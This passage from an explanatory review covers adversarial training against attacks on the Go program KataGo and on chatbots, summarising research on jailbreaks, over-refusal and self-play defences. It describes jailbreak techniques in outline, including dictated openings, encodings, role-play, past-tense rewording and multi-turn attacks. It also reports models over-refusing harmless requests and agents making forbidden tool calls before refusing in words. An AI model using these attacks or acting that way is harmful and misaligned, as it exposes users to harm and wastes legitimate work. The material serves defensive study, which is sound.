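KataGo's developer had already begun the first defence in December 2022, by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. That share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more versions of the attack. The original adversary stopped winning. But after Tseng and colleagues trained it further against the defended program, it won 92% of games with only a slight change of strategy.

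They also found a new kind of attack, the gift adversary, which gets KataGo to give up two stones for no reason. A rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more deeply.

In February 2024, the developer added positions from the gift and continuous adversaries to the training set. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary's at 512 visits had dropped from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained the big adversary, which uses a larger ring, and it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. Its final stage of training took 293 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), compared with about 41,500 for KataGo's own training. The big adversary also beat the December version, so the weakness existed before the February change, and each patch had stopped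 the attacks it included but not this closely related one.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence was closer to the adversarial training that developers now use on language models. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo could beat every adversary it had trained against, and with moderate search it lost only a low single-digit percentage of those games.

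The ninth-round adversary, which KataGo never trained against, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. It had benefited from all the earlier rounds, so Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. The atari adversary started from an early version of the original attacker, which had not yet discovered the cyclic attack and could beat KataGo only when KataGo did no real search. The stall adversary started from the finished version of that attacker. Both found cyclic attacks and won most of their games at 512 visits.

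At 4,096 visits they almost always lost. This is an improvement, since the original attack had won 97% of games against the undefended program at the same setting, but it may not last. The original adversary also progressed slowly for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. A plateau in training therefore doesn't prove that there is no such strategy left to find, and the ninth-round adversary did find one.

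The atari adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, about a third of the roughly 4,400 that the nine rounds took. It used only about 5% as much computation as the defended program, but most of the program's total was KataGo's original training. The attacker still had the advantage, though a smaller one than the 5% suggests. Nearly all the computation in the rounds went into finding attacks rather than learning to resist them once found.

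The defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker. At 4,096 visits each, the original beat the defended version in 66% of games, although the defended version was still far stronger than any human.

The nine rounds seem to have generalised better than the hand-built positions used to train the December 2023 program. The continuous adversary, trained against the December program, won only 5% of games against the program from the nine rounds, while the ninth-round adversary won 66% of games against the December program at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. The hand-built positions still gave some protection against unfamiliar attacks, since the atari adversary won just 4% of games against the December program. The two programs also had different networks, and adversarial games made up a far larger share of training in the nine rounds, so the better result could be due to more practice as much as to an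 opponent that adapts. Resistance to the continuous adversary stopped improving after the fourth round, so the later rounds added little protection against that attack.

### One weakness in many forms

Six of the seven new adversaries in the table used cyclic attacks, which differed in the size and position of the ring and especially in the shape of the small group inside it. A human who knows how to beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all, and an amateur can defend against them virtually every time. KataGo trained on many examples but didn't learn a general defence.

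One possible cause of the weakness was KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and might therefore struggle to recognise a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. The program won two of three games against professionals, but a retrained version of the original adversary beat it 78% of the time. The original adversary had never played against a vision transformer, but it still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

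That leaves self-play as a likely cause. A program that practises only against itself has an opponent with the same blind spots, and may never see the positions that would expose them. The same worry applies to Self-RedTeam, where one model plays both sides. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a more varied population of opponents, or finding more efficient ways to generate many different attacks.

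Later work on other reinforcement-learning agents supports their decision to train new adversaries for each defence. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences with 432 attackers, each trained with different settings. Settings that worked against one defence often failed against another, so a defence can look strong simply because nobody has tuned an attacker to it. Some earlier studies had tried as few as 30 attackers.

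### How far the parallel with language models goes

The Go study is unusually close to the question about language models. It compares training against a mostly fixed set of attacks with training against an opponent that keeps learning, and tests both against attackers trained after the defence was finished. Go also meets three premises of Liu and colleagues' equilibrium theorem that hold only loosely for chatbots: the game is zero-sum, the rules identify the winner without error, and either player may make any legal move. New adversaries still won most of their games, at least at low search, so the premise that most likely failed is the remaining one, that self-play training gets close to an equilibrium.

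A Go program should be easier to defend than a chatbot in several ways. An attacker has at most a few hundred moves to choose from each turn in Go, but can type anything to a chatbot. Resisting attacks doesn't inherently conflict with playing Go well, although the nine-round program did lose some strength. A language model has to balance safety against usefulness, and its training depends on judges that make mistakes. If adversarial training leaves gaps in Go, it probably leaves some in chatbots too.

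Other differences make a language model easier to defend. The Go adversaries were trained for hundreds of GPU-days against a fixed program. A company that runs a chatbot can watch for suspicious accounts, block them and update the model while attackers are still working, though none of that helps once anyone can download the model.

The most important difference is that KataGo can't decline to play. It has to respond to every position, and passing when it is in trouble loses the game. A language model can refuse, and a refusal is a safe answer to almost any harmful request, however strange the wording. The model only has to recognise that a request is harmful, or refuse when it might be, whereas KataGo has to work out the right reply to each new trick. This makes safety easier to achieve than good Go, but it also allows a shortcut that KataGo never had, which is to refuse many harmless requests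 as well.

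## How far refusals learned from fixed prompts carry

Static refusal training can use a broad list of prompts, covering dozens of framings, languages and settings, even though the list doesn't change during training. Adversarial training can also be narrow, as with R2D2, which was trained on new attacks throughout, all of them suffixes. So when a model trained on a fixed list fails on something unfamiliar, the cause could be that the list never changed or that it covered too little. More varied prompts would fix the second problem, but fixing the first requires an attacker in the training loop.

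### Two explanations from 2023

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One is competing objectives. Developers also train models to continue text plausibly and to follow instructions, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these aims against safety. For example, the prompt might tell the model to start its reply with a harmless-looking phrase. Using that phrase is ordinary instruction-following, and a refusal would be a very unlikely continuation of it.

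The other is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from far more kinds of text in pretraining than in safety training. For example, it may have learned an encoding from web text but never seen a refusal of an encoded request. It can then follow such a request but has not learned to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 prompting methods, including a few controls, on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the strongest models. The 32 harmful requests came from the two companies' own safety testing. When asked directly, GPT-4 complied with 3% of them and Claude with none. The strongest single attack, a combination of simpler ones, raised these rates to 94% and 81%. On both models, every request succeeded with at least one of 28 attacks, so an attacker could get an answer by trying each attack on a fixed list, without adapting to the model's responses.

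Both explanations got some support. When the researchers replaced the dictated opening with a plain greeting, the attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. An encoding attack worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 but only 3% of requests to the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't read the encoded text. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, and that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. The evidence for what the safety training lacked is indirect, because neither company had published its training data.

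A popular role-play attack worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 but never on Claude, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. Claude also refused a harmless control request with the same role-play framing, but it still gave in to other kinds of attack. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesises that attacks a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination, and reports support for this.

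### A change of tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that refusals can fail on ordinary wording, not just on unusual inputs such as encodings and elaborate role-plays. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn 100 harmful requests into questions about how people did such things in the past, with up to 20 rewordings of each. An attack counted as a success if any rewording got a harmful answer. The table gives the success rates, as judged by GPT-4.

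| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

The retries explain only part of this, since a single rewording already worked on 57% of the requests to GPT-4o. The choice of judge matters more. Under a second judge, based on Llama-3 70B, the attack success rate was 65% for GPT-4o and 56% for R2D2, so R2D2's place at the bottom of the table is doubtful. R2D2 is still clearly vulnerable, even though it is the only model here trained against an adapting attack. Rewording requests in the past tense is therefore as much a problem for narrow adversarial training as for static refusal training.

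The models in the table are from 2024, so it is best read as a historical record. The study is still relevant because it also tested a fix. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same short refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They mixed the refusals with varying amounts of ordinary conversation and also counted how often the model refused harmless requests on similar topics.

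| Share of refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred fixed examples closed the gap, even for topics that weren't among them, but every mix that closed it completely also caused a lot of over-refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve the trade-off, and the 2% mix already compares well with Llama-3 8B, which refused 19% of the harmless requests and complied with 27% of the attacks. They tested the repair only on direct and past-tense requests, so we can't tell whether the model had learned that rewording doesn't change a request or had just learned about the past tense.

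### A refusal in the first few words

Some of the weakness may have little to do with which prompts a developer picks. A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which studied Gemma and Llama-2 models, argues that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens. If so, an attack that makes the model start its reply by complying gets past most of what the training changed, which would explain why dictating the opening worked in 2023.

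The model's internal state still seems to reflect that an answer is harmful as the model writes it, but the model does not use this information to stop. Partway through harmful answers, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and examined the model's internal state at that point. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart there as the answers got longer, while the signal at the answer's own last token was much fainter.

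Training can extend the effect further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged curriculum with direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Averaged over 200 unsafe answers, the curriculum suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much in total. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the study's scale. The models also better resisted attacks that supply the start of the answer. Shallow refusals therefore seem to be at least partly a fault of the training procedure, one that developers can reduce without an adaptive attacker, since a curriculum still uses prepared examples.

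### From chat to tools

The other large gap is between chat and tool use, where even leading models often take actions they would refuse to describe. *Mind the GAP* tested six leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in simulated jobs with access to sensitive records. All six sometimes made a forbidden call and then refused in words. When explicitly instructed to check authorisation first, they still did this 219 times, in perhaps 4% or 5% of the runs with that instruction. In four of the six domains, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted as forbidden, so in some of these cases the model may have opened a file, seen what it was and declined to pass it on. If the call had made a payment or deleted something, refusing afterwards would not have undone it.

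Measurements of models' internal activity suggest that refusals learned in chat carry over to tool use in a weakened form. Gupta and colleagues measured a pattern of activity that separates harmful from harmless requests in chat. The pattern was weaker in four of their five models when tools were available, and in all five a weaker pattern predicted an unsafe call fairly well. Restoring it to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no call at all. A safety reminder in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, also helped some models a great deal. Among requests each model had refused in chat, the reminder reduced the share that led to an unsafe call from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral-7B.

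Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested the transfer more directly. They gave seven small open models a web address and asked them either to use the page for something harmful or to summarise it. The models fetched the page for 95% to 100% of the harmless requests and 8% to 90% of the harmful ones, so most were already declining some harmful requests. The researchers then trained models to refuse the same harmful requests in plain text, without tool calls. In the three combinations of model and training recipe that kept harmless tool use intact, this training reduced harmful fetching but didn't eliminate it.

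Nawal and colleagues show that refusals learned in chat can affect what a model does with a tool, though the transfer is partial and varies a lot between models. The evidence is modest because each combination had only one training run, the models were tested on requests they had been trained to refuse, and fetching a page is a mild action. A model that doesn't call the tool can still be unsafe. Before this training, Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 8% of harmful requests but gave a harmful answer from memory to another 60%.

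### Reasoning from a written policy

One way to address the mismatch problem is to teach the model the rules along with the examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In the supervised stage, the model learns from answers written with access to the safety policy, but it has to recall the rules itself. OpenAI later used a similar stage for GPT-5. Reinforcement learning follows, with a grader that can read the policy.

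The prompts are sorted by safety category, and the method generates the training answers automatically from the policy text. This counts as static refusal training because no attacker adapts to the model during training, though it is richer than pairing each prompt with a stock refusal.

OpenAI reports that o1 improved the trade-off between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests, compared with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also reports strong generalisation to situations outside the training distribution, but the announcement gives no figures for this. Its main example is a request written in a simple letter-substitution cipher. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the text, works out that the user is trying to trick it, checks the policy and refuses. Wei and colleagues had noted that GPT-4 couldn't reliably follow this cipher but a later model might, and they expected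 such new abilities to create new vulnerabilities. In this one example, which OpenAI chose, the ability to decode also helped the model refuse, which is roughly the parity between safety and capability that Wei and colleagues had asked for.

o1-preview, an early o-series model, still failed on 78% of the past-tense requests by the GPT-4 judge's count and 50% by the other judge's. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, summaries of its reasoning in successful attacks show that it recognised the request might be harmful, then often answered anyway because the question was historical. Its answers tended to be less specific than those of other models. Reasoning helps a model see through a disguise, but o1-preview understood these undisguised questions and misjudged what was acceptable to say.

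The compared models also differ in much besides their safety data, so the gain could come from the policy text, the extra reasoning or general capability.

### Recipes found by automated researchers

Stronger evidence for fixed data comes from a study of whether AI can do safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and deception. Each agent proposed a training recipe, ran it for about half an hour on one GPU, saw the scores and tried again. It never saw the test questions and was not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

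The scores measure how much of the gap between the starting model and a perfect result the training closed. The best recipes closed 67% of it for jailbreaks and 79% for prompt injection. More to the point, the gains carried over in several ways:

- On a benchmark that the agents had no access to, the top recipe beat the starting model for all ten failures. For jailbreaks this was an unseen family of attacks, and for prompt injection it was a move to tasks with tools.
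- In audits where another model invented fresh scenarios and kept up the conversation for as many as five turns, the trained models did better for almost every failure and length.
- The same recipes also worked when the researchers used them to train other models, up to 4.7 times as large.

Of the 1,601 recipes, 94% used templated data, 88% used public datasets and 74% used text written by the target model. About two in five wrapped their training prompts in attack-like material such as false premises or injected instructions. Reinforcement learning was rare, and the study's breakdown of training methods includes no attacker that learned alongside the model. The training sets were small, with a median of about 900 examples for jailbreaks.

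In an early test on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples brought the unfinished version to 65% on the study's alignment score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agents were optimising the audit score itself, so this result is weaker evidence about transfer than the results above.

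Although the data stayed fixed within each run, the agents revised their recipes about 150 times per failure in response to test scores, which is a slow kind of adaptation. The jailbreak recipes also edited the model's internal refusal signal, so their results can't be attributed to the training data alone. Refusing more was also always the easy way to score well. In a variant that scored agents on a single jailbreak benchmark, HarmBench, the recipes that failed an over-refusal check had closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed had closed 28.6%.

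### Fixed prompts in late 2026

The best current models refuse nearly everything on at least one large fixed test. In September 2026, the data company Scale AI gave six models 1,849 human-written prompts that asked for help with cyberattacks. The prompts covered eight kinds of attack capability and used 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the worst performer, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), gave a usable harmful answer to 44% of them. Every closed model stayed below 16%, and the two best stayed below 1%.

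The prompts were a fixed list of single messages with no follow-up, so a persistent attacker would succeed more often than these low failure rates suggest. The rates also can't be credited to static refusal training, because Oathout and colleagues don't describe how the developers trained the models, and a closed model may also have filters around it. The results do show that framings of the type that worked on GPT-4 in 2023 now rarely succeed against the best models when used as a fixed set, and that such a set is no longer much use for ranking those models. Scale itself recommends testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, because that is how attackers use it. It also recommends counting the refusal of a legitimate security question as a failure.

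### Fixed or narrow?

The best test of the difference is another variation of Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which they repeated the search for recipes against prompt injection but scored the agents on one benchmark instead of several. The winning recipe closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so the training made the model worse on the second.

They then did the same for jailbreaks, with three teams each working on a different benchmark. Every team made progress on its own benchmark, with the median agent's best recipe closing between 24% and 79% of the gap. Each team's winning recipe changed the average result by at most 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, on tests the team had not been scored on.

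No attacker was learning in the main study or in these variations. The variations narrowed the target, and most of the transfer disappeared. The researchers narrowed the scoring but let the agents choose any data, so this is evidence about narrow data only to the extent that the agents built their data to suit the score. The result is consistent with Anthropic's finding that training a model on ethical dilemmas resembling a test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not in held-out audits.

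A large set of prompts can still be narrow, as with the 40,293 political prompts that López-Ávila and colleagues generated. For seven of the ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied, the number of training examples was barely correlated with the score.

The training objective matters as well. On sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong), agents restricted to plain supervised training closed at most 4.5% of the gap, even though they could build the data however they liked. The figure rose to 18.7% when they could also train the model to match the word probabilities of a copy of itself, and to 26.4% with no restrictions. This was one failure in one small model, measured only on the benchmarks the agents were optimising. But together with the work on shallow refusals, it suggests that some failures people blame on fixed prompts come from the training objective.

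Narrow training data therefore looks like a bigger problem than fixed data. A varied fixed set can produce refusals that carry over to new topics, some new attacks and, in part, to tools, while a narrow set fails whether or not its attacks adapt. But a fixed set can't reveal what it is missing. A few hundred examples were enough to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests rephrased in the past tense, but only after two researchers had thought to try that attack. They found a failure and turned it into training data by hand, which an adaptive attacker is supposed to do automatically. The case for including such an attacker in training depends on whether it finds kinds of failure that a large, varied fixed set would have missed, and testing this requires comparing it with a good set of fixed attacks.

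## Direct comparisons of fixed attacks with an attacker that learns

Researchers can measure what a learning attacker adds by training copies of the same model in the same way and changing only where the prompts come from. A copy can train on a fixed set of plain requests, on the output of a frozen attacker, or against an attacker that learns alongside it. A frozen attacker works like a very large fixed set of attacks, so comparing models trained against frozen and learning attackers gives the cleanest measure of what adapting adds.

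Researchers have run parts of this comparison on small chat models. Training on attacks teaches a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones much better than training on plain requests does. Letting the attacker learn adds less, and the two studies that measured it differ on what it adds.

### Self-play against a fixed list

Liu and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam on five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their 26,000 training prompts came from WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset of harmful and harmless requests in plain and disguised versions. They used only the plain versions, half of them harmful. In self-play, the attacker rewrote half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones, and the defender received the rest unchanged.

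The main reward combines the classifiers' three judgements of each exchange. If h is the reward for avoiding harm and r the reward for refusing correctly, the defender earns:

| | Refusal | Safe answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | h + r | h − r | −h − r |
| Harmless prompt | h − r | h + r | −h + r |

The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, plus the bonuses for format and for keeping the seed's intent. Because one model plays both roles, Liu and colleagues rescale each role's rewards separately before updating the shared parameters. They found this step critical.

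The defender-only control had the same reinforcement learning and the same source of prompts but no attacker. The paper describes this as training on static attack data, but the prompts were all plain requests, so the control apparently never saw a disguised one, while the self-play defender saw thousands. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of seeing any attacks at all from the effect of an attacker that learns.

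These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B. The first three columns of figures give attack success rates.

| Training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | Disguised harmless prompts refused | Conversation win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 0.8% | 36.9% |
| Defender-only | 51.4% | 8.3% | 12.2% | 1.7% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 21.0% |
| Defender-only + supervised data | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
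| Self-play + supervised data | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 3.1% | 38.1% |

The WildJailbreak column uses the dataset's disguised harmful prompts, which neither model trained on. Other researchers had already computed the HarmBench attacks against older models. DAN, short for "do anything now", is a set of prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares each model's answers with a strong reference model's.

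Self-play alone was much safer than the control on all three attack sets, but both models became much worse at conversation. Liu and colleagues fixed this by mixing in 30,000 supervised examples with answers written by the original model. This made the self-play model less safe. Its lead over the control shrank from 24.2 percentage points to 13.3 on WildJailbreak and disappeared on DAN.

Much of the damage to the model's conversational ability seems to come from making it write out private reasoning in a fixed format. A self-play version trained without that format or any supervised data kept a win rate of 37.7%, and 30.8% of the WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it. On Llama-3.1-8B, though, the same version refused 47% of the disguised harmless prompts.

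With supervised data included, self-play beat the control on WildJailbreak for all five models, by between 4.5 and 19.2 points. On DAN, the control did better on four of the five models, but by less than one point each time. Differences on HarmBench were also small, and the control was marginally better on two models. The largest gains came on a version of Llama whose refusals had already been removed. On that model, self-play also raised the refusal rate for disguised harmless prompts from 10.6% to 19.4%.

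Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than the control because the attacker's turns increase the number of training samples by half. With the supervised data, the extra time fell to about 15% on Qwen2.5-7B and to zero on Llama-3.1-8B. A run took only a few hours on four GPUs, so training time is little reason to reject the method at this scale. But nobody tested how the control would perform if it were given the extra training time.

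### Live attacks and repeat tests

The attacks in the table are fixed prompts. Liu and colleagues also tested their finished Qwen models against attacks that adapt to the model's responses. PAIR's success rate against the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. X-Teaming, in which one model plans a conversation and another carries it out, remained far more effective. It tried ten plans of up to three turns for each of 50 harmful requests. Its success rate fell from 88% to 62% on the smallest Qwen model, from 88% to 80% on the middle one and from 76% to 66% on the largest. The middle model's improvement is a difference of only four requests out of 50.

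Liu and colleagues ran these live attacks only on the original and self-play models, not on the defender-only control trained on fixed prompts. Their results therefore show that self-play protects better against an adaptive attacker than no further training does, but not whether it protects better than training on fixed prompts.

Other groups have since tested the released 7-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam model, including Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, and Wen and colleagues, in their work on MAGIC. Both groups confirmed the improvement on WildJailbreak, where attack success fell from 69.6% to 41.1% in Paulus and colleagues' tests and from 70.1% to 44.2% in Wen and colleagues' tests. They found almost no change on DAN, where Liu and colleagues had reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%. Paulus and colleagues measured 36.3% both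 before and after training, and Wen and colleagues measured 32.7% before and 32.3% after. The three groups judged the answers in different ways, which may fully explain the disagreement, but a gain that depends on how answers are judged is weak evidence of improvement.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the X-Teaming test with 158 requests and a larger attacking model. At least one of ten attack plans succeeded for 94.9% of requests to the original model and 89.9% of requests to the Self-RedTeam model. Of the individual plans, 50.7% succeeded against the original model and 50.4% against the Self-RedTeam model. By that measure, self-play on single messages gave almost no protection in a longer conversation. MAGIC's defender had also trained on single messages but did somewhat better. At least one plan succeeded for 85.4% of requests, and 43.0% of individual plans succeeded.

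### Adding a frozen attacker

MAGIC and AdvGame, the method of Paulus and colleagues, both include the control that Self-RedTeam lacks. Both use separate models for attacker and defender and take their seed prompts from the plain parts of WildJailbreak.

In MAGIC, the attacker and defender take turns training, switching every 15 steps. Because an ordinary chat model often refuses to write attacks, Wen and colleagues first warm up the attacker on example attacks that cover 20 tactics, with reasoning written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One control trains the defender on plain prompts with no attacker. Another trains it against the warmed-up attacker, which is kept frozen.

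AdvGame trains the attacker and the defender at the same time. Its judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt instead of scoring each one. For harmful requests, an answer that offers safe, related information counts as better than a bare refusal.

AdvGame rewards its attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, rather than simply reversing the defender's reward. With a reversed reward, the attacker could also win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good deflection. Paulus and colleagues argue that reversing the reward makes the attacker's job too easy and leaves the defender fragile. In their control, the attacker learns only to write in the right format.

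All three methods were tested on WildJailbreak's disguised prompts. Each cell below gives the success rate of harmful prompts, then the refusal rate for harmless ones, both in percent. The Self-RedTeam figures are for the version without supervised data, and a dash marks a missing control or figure.

| Method and model | Before training | Plain prompts | Frozen attacker | Learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
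| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 / 0.8 | 59.4 / 1.5 | – | 31.8 / 6.0 |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 / 0.8 | 2.4 / 50.4 | 12.7 / 8.4 | 19.8 / 3.2 |
| MAGIC, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.9 / 0.8 | 7.3 / 48.8 | 2.8 / 32.0 | 28.1 / 4.4 |
| AdvGame, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6 / 0.0 | – | 16.6 / – | 8.5 / 5.6 |

The two plain-prompt controls in the table gave surprisingly different results. Liu et al. and Wen et al. started from the same Qwen model, drew plain prompts from the same dataset and used reinforcement learning with almost the same rewards. After training, one control still complied with most disguised harmful prompts and refused almost no harmless ones, while the other blocked nearly all harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones.

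The two recipes differ in several settings. MAGIC uses a higher learning rate and no penalty for drifting from the original model, and its judge counts even "controversial" answers as unsafe. Any of these differences could make a model refuse more often.

The reward also favours refusal when the model is uncertain whether a prompt is harmful. MAGIC sets h to 1 and r to 0.5. Suppose the defender assigns probability p to a prompt being harmful, and would give a harmful answer if it complied with a harmful prompt. By the reward table above, refusing earns 0.5 + p on average and answering earns 1.5 − 3p, so refusing is better whenever p is above 25%. This hardly matters during training, because plain harmful and harmless prompts are usually easy to tell apart. But a disguised harmless prompt looks suspicious, and a defender that was not trained on any may well assign it a probability of harm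 above 25%.

An attacker that also disguises harmless requests gives the defender practice at this distinction. On Qwen, both the frozen and the learning attacker cut refusals of harmless prompts from 50% to below 10%, while attack success rose by 10 to 17 points. The average of the two error rates, which treats them as equally bad, is 26.4% after training on plain prompts, 10.6% with the frozen attacker and 11.5% with the learning one. On Llama, the averages are 28.1%, 17.4% and 16.3%. In Self-RedTeam, replacing plain prompts with self-play reduced the average from 30.5% to 18.9%. In both studies, most of the benefit comes from including attacks in training.

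In MAGIC, letting the attacker learn mainly made the defender less cautious, so it answered more disguised requests, both harmful and harmless. This makes sense because the attacker earns a reward for every harmless request the defender refuses, and a better attacker makes harmless requests look more dangerous. The defender then has to learn to answer them. Training against the learning attacker also harmed conversation less. On Qwen, the win rate fell from 33.7% before training to 33.2% with the learning attacker and 23.5% with the frozen one.

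Another MAGIC variant gives better evidence that learning helps. Its attacker learned throughout but had no warm-up on example attacks. The average of the two error rates was 10.2% on Qwen and 10.1% on Llama, the lowest for each model. The improvement over the frozen attacker is negligible on Qwen but about seven points on Llama. However, the frozen attacker had the warm-up, so learning wasn't the only difference between the two. The Qwen model trained with this variant also complied with 18.8% of plain harmful requests from HarmBench, far more than any other trained version.

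These numbers need some care because MAGIC's tables are inconsistent. Attack success against the plain-prompt control on Qwen is 2.4% in one table and 12.7% in another, and the higher figure would make that control look even worse. More importantly, attack success against the finished Llama defender is 14.7% in the main results, not 28.1%. If the lower figure is right, training against the learning attacker works clearly better on Llama than training against the frozen one.

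In AdvGame, by contrast, replacing a frozen attacker with a learning one cut attack success from 16.6% to 8.5% on WildJailbreak and from 15.0% to 10.3% on DAN, but made almost no difference on HarmBench (5.1% against 4.7%). Training against the frozen attacker still achieved 82% to 99% of the total improvement, depending on the test. The comparison has no over-refusal figure for the frozen version, so the defender trained against the learning attacker may have gained some of its lead by refusing more.

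Other design choices had larger effects than whether the attacker learned. When Paulus and colleagues replaced the paired judge with one that scores each answer separately, attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. AdvGame normally samples its training texts from a running average of recent versions of each model, and attack success rose to 49.5% when the researchers used only the latest versions. Training against a badly tuned learning attacker can therefore easily produce a less robust model than training against a well-tuned frozen one.

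AdvGame was also less successful on Llama-3.1-8B. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 58.6% to 6.4%, but refusals of disguised harmless prompts rose from 1.2% to 30.1%. On DAN, attack success fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%.

In live attacks on the Qwen defender, PAIR's success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2% and TAP's from 48.8% to 10.0%, both far below the rates against Self-RedTeam. Machine-optimised suffixes succeeded 25.3% of the time against AdvGame, slightly more often than the 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. This fits the theory's prediction that protection fades as attacks become less like those in training, since Paulus and colleagues deliberately trained only against readable text. They, too, published no live attacks on the frozen-attacker version alongside these results.

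### A memory for old attacks

A defender that trains only on the attacker's latest attacks may forget the earlier ones. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Safety Self-Play. One model acts as both attacker and defender, as in Self-RedTeam, and a judge scores each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful). The attacker's reward is (score − 1) / 4 and the defender's is (5 − score) / 4, so the two always add up to 1.

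The new element is a pool of failures. When the defender's reward is below 0.5, the attack goes into the pool. When the attacker's reward is below 0.5, the harmful goal it was working on goes into a separate pool. Training then revisits cases from both pools in order of a priority score:

priority = (1 − latest reward) + √2 × √(ln N / (n + 1))

Here N is the number of cases in the pool and n is how often training has replayed this one. The first term raises the scores of difficult cases, and the second raises the scores of cases that training has rarely replayed. A case leaves the pool once its reward reaches 0.5, so the first term can differ by at most 0.5 between cases. The pools settle at about 80 cases each, and at that size a case that has never been replayed always comes before one that has been replayed once, no matter how hard the replayed one is. The rule therefore mostly ensures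 that training replays every case.

Without the pool, the two reward curves mirrored each other and oscillated around 0.5, with no lasting progress on either side. Wang and colleagues attribute this to each role overfitting to the other's current state. The oscillation resembles the endless cycling that can keep a zero-sum game from reaching equilibrium. With the pool, training resolved and removed most of the early failures, though a few remained to the end.

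On Qwen2.5-7B, the average success rate of six attack methods was 77.7% without a defence, 5.1% after self-play without replay and 2.0% with the full method. Replay clearly helps, but self-play produced most of the reduction. The particular rule for prioritising cases matters less. On one of the four models, picking cases from the pool at random worked slightly better against half of the attacks.

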